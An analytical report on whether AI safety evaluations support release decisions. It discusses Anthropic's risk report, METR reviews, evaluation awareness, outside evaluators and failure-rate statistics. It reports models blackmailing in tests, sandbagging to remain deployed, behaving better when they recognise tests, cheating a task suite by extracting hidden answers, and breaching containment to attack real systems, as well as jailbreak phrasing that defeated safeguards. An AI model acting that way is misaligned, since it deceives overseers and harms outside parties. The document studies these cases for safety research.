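In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the responses in which the model behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the model's ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of that data reduced it to about 1%.

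After the company trained a model on cases like those in the test, misbehaviour almost disappeared on the test but did not fall in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

Anthropic had used such training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Its low score on the blackmail test therefore did not reliably predict its behavior elsewhere.

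Training on a different kind of material did carry over beyond the test. The team wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These differ from the tests because the model has nothing to gain and takes no action. About 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of imitation tests had, and the resulting model also did better on an older version of the audits. A large improvement on a test is therefore not suspicious in itself, but it is more meaningful when the training looked nothing like the test.

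This evidence comes only from Anthropic, which used its own audits and mostly studied its smaller models. The audits also cover a limited set of situations, so they can miss problems just as the original tests did. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting that the simple remedy had worked, which makes its finding to the contrary more credible.

The blackmail test's scenarios, documentation and scorer stayed the same throughout, so an assessor who graded it before and after the training would have had no reason to change the grade. Checking for sandbagging wouldn't have helped, since the model wasn't hiding anything. The checks against downstream properties at BRL 7 might have caught the problem, but only if somebody had repeated them on the newly trained model.

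A company that wants to rely on a test of this kind should therefore record whether it trained the model on anything similar, and keep at least one other test away from the people who prepare the training data. Outsiders can't learn either fact from the benchmark, however carefully they grade it.

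## Observations of safety evaluations in deployment decisions

Anthropic has also published a good deal about how it uses test results in its decisions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July, including Model 2, which it keeps for internal work. Anthropic rates each kind of risk in words, and in this report it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

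### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic calls a model's processing misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Pervasive misalignment occurs in a broad range of situations, so testers should come across it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only in conditions narrow enough that testers may miss it.

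The company breaks its argument into eight claims. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through them one by one, and the table draws on that account and on the outline of the company's report.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Evaluations of whether models can reason without showing it, disguise their actions or act only selectively |
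| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed misbehaviour, which Anthropic considers unsystematic or a by-product of pursuing a task |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, a review of the training process, and alignment evaluations |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Mostly past experience |
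| 5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring, security, and the argument that a model would give itself away while planning |
| 6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Partly claim 1 |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | The argument that eight listed pathways cover the serious dangers |

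The eighth claim is that the risk from misalignment somebody engineers on purpose, for example by planting training data, is low.

Evaluations are the main support only for claim 1, and claim 3 rests on both evaluations and other evidence. Anthropic's leaders would therefore have learned little about claims 4 to 7 from accurate readiness grades for every test.

Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail without Claim 1, so much of the argument depends on tests of whether models can hide things. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects to the evidence for it because a model that was very good at hiding things might also hide them in the tests.

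Anthropic lists four ways it could be wrong. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and evaluation awareness may be more common. Some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Capabilities and tendencies may also change suddenly as models get larger. The first three are doubts about whether the tests can detect what they are meant to.

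Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes objections like these without changing its conclusions. That is a little harsh, since the company did raise the rating, though in response to incidents during testing rather than a test score. By its own account the claims supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes this to recently disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

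### Where METR disagreed

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned the methodology Anthropic used to support that rating.

METR's agreement is fairly weak confirmation, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". If Anthropic had misread a test result, the reviewers would probably have repeated the mistake. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions were changed.

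In a May review of the February report's section on AI automating research and development, METR (2026) had similarly agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence inadequate. METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of Anthropic's survey about how people used the model, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. With only the report as evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

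Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right, but that is little evidence that the survey was reliable, so anyone who studies whether evaluations predict outcomes should be careful with a case like this.

METR had much better access for its November review of the same subject. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The disagreement about the threshold still matters, because a company that believes it is below a threshold has less reason to act on it.

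After the next release, Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had again decided its model did not cross the threshold, days after METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. METR's estimate covered the company's research as a whole, so a readiness grade for any single test of the model would have done little to settle the dispute.

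### Saturated tests and their replacements

The threshold was hard to judge partly because Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of AI research had saturated. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this left the company less confident in its "low" rating. In the September system card, Anthropic relied instead on a comparison with its own researchers, measures of how much the model speeds up their work, and outside testing by METR.

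These replacements can measure higher levels of capability, and they are closer to the question Anthropic needs to answer. But they are harder to check than a set of coding tasks, which an outsider can re-run. To check them in the same way, an outsider would have to repeat the company's research programme without the model and see how much slower it was, which isn't possible.

The card also describes a test of whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. Anthropic ran the test on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated people.

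Both reasons are fair. A saturated test can't show how much more persuasive the new model is, and fooling a simulated voter may be easier than fooling a real one. But calling the result inconclusive leaves open what precautions to take. When OpenAI had similar doubts about Astra's biology tests, it treated the model as High. Both companies would have learned of their tests' weaknesses from a low readiness grade, but they would still have had to choose between calling the result inconclusive and treating the model as High.

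Trials with human experts are less prone to saturation. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had experts work with the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card:

- 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
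- No submission from any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare expertise needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would have led to the opposite decision. The question is reasonable because the results were mixed, with the time saved nearly doubling but feasibility staying low. Feasibility seems more relevant to whether a model can replace an expert, and the participants' statements are weak evidence because there was no comparison group without the model. Still, naming the deciding measure in advance would prevent a company from choosing whichever one suits it after seeing the results.

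### Similar index scores, different work

A benchmark that still separates models may not measure the difference that matters for a decision. Anthropic's figures for Model 2 are an example. They measure capability, not safety, but capability at AI research affects one of the company's safety thresholds. The model was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, a lead Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the model because Anthropic didn't give it many general skills. The more specific test is surely the better guide to whether AI is speeding up AI research.

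### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's automated audit tests a model for misbehaviour in many simulated situations. A model may behave better when it recognises the audit, so the company also estimates how often that recognition affects the model's behaviour.

An investigator examines each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A 1 means no sign of evaluation awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean weak signs, or awareness unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

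cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or higher, from the Mythos 5.2 system card.

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema gives Anthropic credit for measuring this at all, but objects that the card contains almost no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. cheema also finds the card's wording confusing enough to leave the true prevalence unclear. The post has drawn no comments, from Anthropic or anyone else.

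A score of 6 means that awareness shaped a choice, but the choice could be trivial. A model that suspects a test might explain a refusal at greater length, or it might decide not to sabotage the code it is working on, and both could score 6. The score also depends on a judge's interpretation of internal readings, and nobody has shown that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness.

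If awareness prevented all misbehaviour in the 43% of transcripts, and those transcripts are otherwise like the rest, then all the misbehaviour the audit found came from the other 57%. The rate without awareness would be roughly 1.75 times the measured rate (1/0.57). A measured rate of 1% would become 1.75%, which would seldom change a decision.

The trouble is that the aware transcripts probably aren't like the rest. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the clear cases of the model mentioning a test came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from ones designed to suggest testing. If a model recognises exactly the situations in which it would do the most damage, the measured rate could be far too low, and the 43% gives no upper limit on the error. (The same summary puts internal awareness in Mythos Preview at about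 29%, but that may be a different measure, so it isn't safe to draw a trend from it.)

Researchers could help answer cheema's question by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested, running the same scenarios again and comparing the misbehaviour in the two runs. Anthropic has already worked on this method, and its April system card for Mythos Preview includes a section on inhibiting those representations. The results would need some caution because the suppression may be incomplete or may disturb other things, but they would come much closer to answering the question than a count of transcripts does.

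In the Risk Report, Anthropic argues that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the company's alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, that a safe model passes an alignment test 95% of the time, and that a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 1%. If the dangerous model usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 4.7%. The company then learns almost nothing from a pass, even though the test still works well on safe models.

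Other developers' models also recognise tests. The LessWrong forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark by the testing organisation Apollo. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It also sandbagged to remain deployed, which is harder to dismiss than a passing remark about a test.

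### Tests that were not safe to run

In summer 2026, developers disclosed that several test environments had failed to contain the models being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. A containment failure at OpenAI ended in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

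The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its evaluation to the internet. In 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

An instrument therefore has to be safe to run as well as accurate. Kwa's nine benchmark levels don't cover this. AgentStripes checks how well an agent's own code is isolated, but it grades agents, not the tests run on them. Safety also conflicts with the usual advice to make test conditions realistic. A hacking test with internet access is closer to a real attack, and testers usually switch off the model's safeguards to find out everything it can do. The most informative version of the test may then be the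 one that could do the most harm.

Finding out what had happened also took a long time. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The office of US Representative Casar asked whether the company could confirm that there were no others. There was a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. In an initial scan, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its own evaluations.

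Mowshowitz considers this delay a problem for the claim that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. The incidents don't refute that claim, because it concerns deliberate attempts at catastrophe inside Anthropic, where the company watches more closely than it does in an outside partner's test. But they are a good reason to ask for evidence that the monitoring works.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in previous system cards. Earlier evaluations had apparently detected the right tendencies, but the misalignment rating stayed at "very low" until outsiders had suffered the consequences.

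Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are better training and awareness of being evaluated. Improvement from training should carry over to real use, but much of any improvement from awareness may not. To settle the matter, they would need to measure the effect of awareness.

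### A subject that changes every few months

Hardware doesn't usually create this doubt. A rocket valve doesn't detect a vacuum chamber test and seal more tightly for it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did detect emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. A language model can develop the ability to detect tests without anyone intending it.

Engineers can also test the same valve design for years, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. Between the two releases, the share of audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice rose from 35% to 43%. Even if Anthropic had not changed the audit, a good result for the newer model would have deserved less confidence.

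A new model can also make a test unreliable in ways its designers didn't plan for. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, using a suite it had already used on other models. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. A grade based on earlier models would have overstated the suite's reliability for Sol, even though the tasks were no worse than before.

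Outside reviews also lag behind model releases. The August report covered models as of 15 July. When METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for seven weeks. The review of the research section came out four days before Mythos 5.2. Both reviews are useful for judging Anthropic's method, but neither could serve as a check on the newest model before its release.

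Anthropic handles frequent model releases by updating its existing argument instead of writing a new one each time. The September system card has sections on how Mythos 5.1 changes the August analysis. This is sensible when the changes are small, and with ten weeks between releases it may be the only practical way. But it departs from Mankins's rule that an upgrade doesn't inherit the readiness level of the system it improves. Several small changes can add up to a model quite different from the one for which Anthropic wrote the full argument.

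An evaluation's grade can therefore expire even if the test stays the same. The shortest period GAO's experts suggested was one month, and a new release could come out even in that time. So the AgentStripes rule, under which a level lapses with the next version, suits evaluations better than any fixed period. For an evaluation, the next version could be a new version of the model under test, the tasks or the scorer.

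### What developers publish and what nobody can observe

Most of these observations come from Anthropic because it chose to disclose them. In August, the company also disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and it revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons as a result. A developer that had the same gap but did not disclose it would look safer, so a count of published failures is a poor way to compare companies and can't show how often evaluations mislead the people who rely on them.

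Outside evaluators usually publish on terms that the developer has agreed to. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about Sol. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November review, although METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected METR's findings. Publishing on these terms is much better than not publishing, but readers still can't inspect all the evidence.

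Releases show even less about whether the ratings for catastrophic risk are right. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces one model in two versions, with strong safeguards for the public and looser ones for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. If neither version contributes to a catastrophe, it will be hard to tell whether the ratings were right, because the safeguards may have prevented one.

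Even a long run of releases would hardly help in estimating the risk of catastrophe. If each release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, 30 releases would pass without one 97% of the time, and if the chance were 1 in 100, they would still do so 74% of the time. By then the developers would have replaced the models many times, and probably most of the tests.

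## Criteria for resting a deployment decision on an evaluation

Companies have to judge an evaluation before they rely on it, because they can't wait for outcomes to show whether it was good enough. Developers and outside testers have begun to publish advice on how to do that. Much of the advice is good, but everyone who wrote it has a stake in what the others adopt.

### Four sets of guidance

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is for outsiders who test models' capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI wants their reports to state which claim the test was meant to support and why the result is valid. The claim may be about what a model can do when testers try hard, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models under equal conditions. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendencies.

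In November, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covered much of that missing subject. It recommends ways to design, run and report tests of a model's propensity to cause harm. In a test case, a user might ask for something harmful, or ask an innocent question to which a bad answer is dangerous, such as the right dose of a drug. Anthropic admits that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

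The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) mainly describes what the forum's members do, and does not cover safeguards or outside assessment. Its simplest method compares a new model with an older one that the company already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation is an uplift study that uses a stand-in for much of an attack.

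Apollo Research tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify or falsify what a developer claims about its models. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), also from Apollo, lists four claims that a developer must be able to make: training did not reward subversion, strong evaluations found no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and the developer would detect the reasoning behind it. Only the second claim rests mainly on tests that a readiness level would grade.

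Developers have products to release, and when they advise outsiders on testing, they influence how those products are evaluated. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This is technically reasonable, because many users will work through Codex and a bare interface can make a model look weaker, but it also makes the company's product part of the test setup. However, OpenAI's main advice is to try harder to bring out a model's capabilities, which goes against its short-term interest because higher capability scores lead to demands for more safeguards.

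Apollo stands to gain work and influence if companies have to use outside evaluators. It generally charges market rates to the companies it evaluates, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still have a reason to be lenient.

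### Eight criteria and the failures behind them

The criteria below come from published advice and from documented failures. Each is marked "published" if someone who writes about AI evaluations recommends it, or "inferred" if it follows from the failure listed beside it.

| Criterion | Failure it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A stated claim and context of use | People use one result for two different decisions | Published |
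| Evidence that the score tracks the construct | A bias test mostly measures reasoning | Published |
| Agreement across scorers and repeated runs | The same responses pass with one scorer and fail with four others | Published, but checking whether a second scorer would change the decision is inferred |
| Enough range to separate models near the threshold | A saturated test gives an inconclusive result | Published for range in general, inferred for the threshold |
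| Adequate effort to draw out the model's abilities | A low score reflects a small budget | Published |
| Checks for awareness and sandbagging | A model behaves better because it recognises the test | Published |
| Independent assessment | The Navy leaves a reactor off its own list of critical technologies | Published, but letting whoever relies on the result choose the assessors is inferred |
| An expiry condition | A grade outlives the model that testers based it on | Mostly inferred |

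The claim comes first because it determines how much the other criteria require. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist at CSET, suggests asking what biologists ask when they discuss a paper, which is what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. Batalis gives the example of a model that can find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol. This ability isn't direct evidence that the model can help a user work out why a real experiment failed. In Kane's terms, the extrapolation from the first task to the second still needs its own evidence.

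To show that a score measures what it is meant to measure, testers first have to define success and failure. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks for precise definitions that cite the research behind them and count both harm and excessive refusal as failures. Testers also have to read what the model did. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after METR's reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. A company with a 10-hour threshold would have reached opposite decisions from the same runs, depending on which estimate it used. Faulty tasks can also lower a score, for example if a file the model needs is missing.

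Testers can check a second scorer by rescoring stored responses, without running the model again. If the second scorer changes the decision, the company has to explain which scorer's definition of failure fits its claim. Otherwise, the disagreement hardly matters. For repeated runs, the Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same thing in several wordings. The company should then report a margin of error. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically omit it.

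A test can separate most models well and still be imprecise at the score that triggers a decision, so the range criterion concerns the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum wants benchmarks with little saturation and suggests looking more closely at models whose results are near a threshold. Item response theory gives a rough measure of how much question difficulty matters. In its common form, with a sharpness of 1, a question three units too easy for a model gives only about 18% as much information about its ability as a question at the right level. Testers would need more than five such easy questions to learn as much as they would from one at the right level.

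Testing effort matters most when a company wants to rely on a low score. OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AISI in which a model's performance at attacking simulated networks improved by up to 59% when testers raised its budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the best score was only a lower bound. OpenAI recommends testing with the strongest credible set-up that a capable user would have, including tools and software that keeps track of a long task. A sensible rule would be to stop when the score levels off or the cost exceeds what the attackers in the threat model could afford. Past that point, a test of safeguards can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it is.

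The same kind of effort can defeat safeguards. AISI's experts found a way of phrasing requests that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking material for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build software that reused it throughout a long interaction. If testers had only typed in the requests one at a time, their results could have supported a claim about casual misuse but not about misuse by experts.

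Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 shows why good behaviour is hard to interpret. According to OpenAI, Apollo made sure the model understood that high scores might lead its developers to erase some of its knowledge or block its release. The model scored 100% on two versions of the task and 99.6% on another, so it did not appear to underperform. But Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. The model may have answered honestly because it suspected it was being tested.

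The problem recurred in October with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Apollo Research found that Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models but mentioned being tested much more often, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement. cheema describes a suitable aim, evaluation invariance, which means that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. This is better than requiring that a model never notice a test, which would soon disqualify most tests of the best models. Counting mentions of testing can't establish evaluation invariance. A falling count could mean that a model is hiding its awareness, which Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to do better.

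An expiry condition should name events as well as a date. Training on cases similar to the test should count as such an event, as a new version of the model, tasks or scorer does. METR reran models after it expanded its tasks and changed software, which OpenAI cites as good practice. The threshold can change too. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A test that suited the old wording may not measure what the new wording requires, even if neither the test nor the model has changed.

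### Outside evaluators

The summer's incidents strengthened the case for outside evaluators. Until recently, these evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. In September, the leaders of several AI companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

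More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want several evaluator organisations in each company, with freedom to publish disagreements, direct contact with the board, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work. Funding has to be secure enough that an unflattering report doesn't put it at risk. Secure funding would address the incentive to please the company in the hope of another contract, which a ban on outcome-based fees doesn't remove.

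Anthropic went some way towards this in October with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announces that a team from METR will have employee-like access and publish its results. It also requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR published its review of the misalignment argument five days later, but the review was done before these terms. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to be done under different terms from this one.

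OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four good choices but argues that their access falls short of what chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Goodfire fits awkwardly among them because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work, and because OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may help make the models safer, but that doesn't tell the public whether OpenAI's claims are true.

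Apollo's agreement is closer to an independent check. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. Readers may therefore see a conclusion without its evidence, but they will know that something is missing.

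Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a point in its title that is easy to miss in these negotiations. Access only gives evaluators an opportunity to find evidence. If evaluators have full access but never search the right logs, the company's claim remains as uncertain as it was. Apollo Research similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

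Testing specific claims is a good way to get evidence from access, since everyone can see what would count against the company. For example, one confirmed attempt would refute Apollo's claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. A search that finds no attempts supports the claim only to the extent that it would have found one. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for models that had broken out of tests, it missed one of the four incidents. Evaluators who find nothing should therefore plant known examples in the logs and report what share their search finds.

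Independence also depends on who does the choosing. In all these arrangements the developer picks its own evaluators, much as GAO found that programme managers often recruit their own review teams. A regulator, an insurer or at least the company's board would be better placed to choose, because they have more to lose from false reassurance. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, which is a cheaper precaution but leaves both groups working for the same employer. (Anthropic's August report also contains Claude's own review of the risk assessment. That might catch mistakes, but it obviously isn't independent when the risk in question is that Claude is misaligned.)

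### Three hundred runs without a failure

Suppose a company sends a model 300 requests for dangerous help, with its safeguards switched on, and the model never gives any. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

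A failure rate of 1% would still produce 10,000 failures a day if a deployed system received a million similar requests daily. Ruling out lower rates takes many more evaluation runs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failures per million requests | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | About 3 million |

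The same 300 requests could be enough to rank two models. If the first model fails on none of them and a second fails on 12, the first is almost certainly safer on requests of this kind. If the two were equally safe, all 12 failures would fall to the same model only about once in 2,300 tries. A company would therefore have good evidence for choosing the first model, but it wouldn't know whether that model will fail 10,000 times a day or never.

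An evaluation can also rank models correctly despite faults that would make its estimate of the failure rate unreliable. If the scorer misses half of all failures, the company can only say that the true rate is below about 2%, or 20,000 failures a day. But the ranking will probably still be right as long as the scorer misses failures about equally often for both models.

Comparing a new model with an older one can help justify a release if the company already knows that the older model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum's simplest method works this way. The conclusion is only as good as the evidence about the older model. If the company released the older model because it did better than its own predecessor, somebody still has to find out whether any of them was safe.

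The 1% bound depends on several assumptions, and adding runs doesn't fix all of them. One assumption is that the runs are independent. If the company wrote only 30 requests and ran each ten times, and the model always responded to a given request in the same way, the 300 runs are effectively 30, and the bound rises to about 9.5%, or 95,000 failures a day.

The test requests also have to resemble real ones. Even a random sample of real requests can easily miss a rare trick. If one request in 1,000 uses a phrasing that always gets past the safeguards, a sample of 300 will include no example 74% of the time, while users will send 1,000 such requests a day. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. This is why OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as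 well as the success rate.

Finally, the model has to behave the same way in the test and in use. A model that recognises all 300 requests as a test and refuses for that reason would probably refuse three million of them too. The bound would then be extremely tight but describe only how the model behaves in tests. The company also needs evidence of evaluation invariance, which a larger sample can't provide.

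### One level, a profile or a written argument

A company could report this result in several ways to whoever approves the release. Suppose outsiders have checked the requests and two scorers agree, but nobody has measured the effect of evaluation awareness.

| Format | What the decision-maker reads | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| One level | "BRL 6" | Which decision the test suits, and which criterion is weakest |
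| Profile by criterion | "Scorers: agree. Range: too few runs for rare failures. Awareness: effect unmeasured." (and so on) | Whether the weaknesses matter for this decision |
| Written argument | "On requests like these, the model fails less than 1% of the time if it behaves alike in use. Nobody has tested that condition." | How this test compares with others |

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes something close to a profile. Based on a survey of 25 earlier works, it offers a checklist for reporting an evaluation's background, design choices and the reasons for them, which companies could include in their system cards. A profile makes gaps hard to hide because somebody has to either fill in the entry for awareness or leave it blank. It also makes tests easy to compare. But eight entries of equal size can suggest that the criteria are equally important, even though a weakness in range doesn't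 matter for ranking two models and invalidates a claim that failures are very rare.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a strong case for written arguments in *Declare and Justify*. They want regulators to require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that the threat model is complete and that testers drew out the model's abilities. Under their proposal, developers who can't justify these assumptions adequately would have to halt development. They also think that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions well, so their rule, taken literally, might stop much of today's frontier development. Some people would welcome that, but the prospect gives regulators a strong incentive to accept weak justifications.

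Of the three, only a written argument connects the score to the decision, so it should count the most. But written arguments can be long. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is about 60 pages and covers only one kind of risk. A skilled writer can also make a weak argument persuasive, whereas a blank entry in a profile remains visible.

Defenders of levels reply that decision-makers need a short summary. An executive with one afternoon and forty test results will not read forty arguments, and without an official summary will probably rely on whatever a colleague says in the meeting. Levels can also have gates, as in AgentStripes. For example, assessors might award a 6 only if a test meets a minimum on each of the eight criteria, which is a good reply to the complaint about averages.

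Levels could also carry more information than Kwa's do. Yu and colleagues mention Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers tie to target probabilities of dangerous failure. In IEC 61508, the main international standard, equipment that acts only when something goes wrong may fail up to once in 10 demands at level 1 and once in 10,000 at level 4, with each level ten times as strict as the last. On failure rate alone, 300 runs without a failure would support level 2, and level 4 would take about 30,000. Readers can at least tell how far apart these levels are. But the probabilities are useful only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

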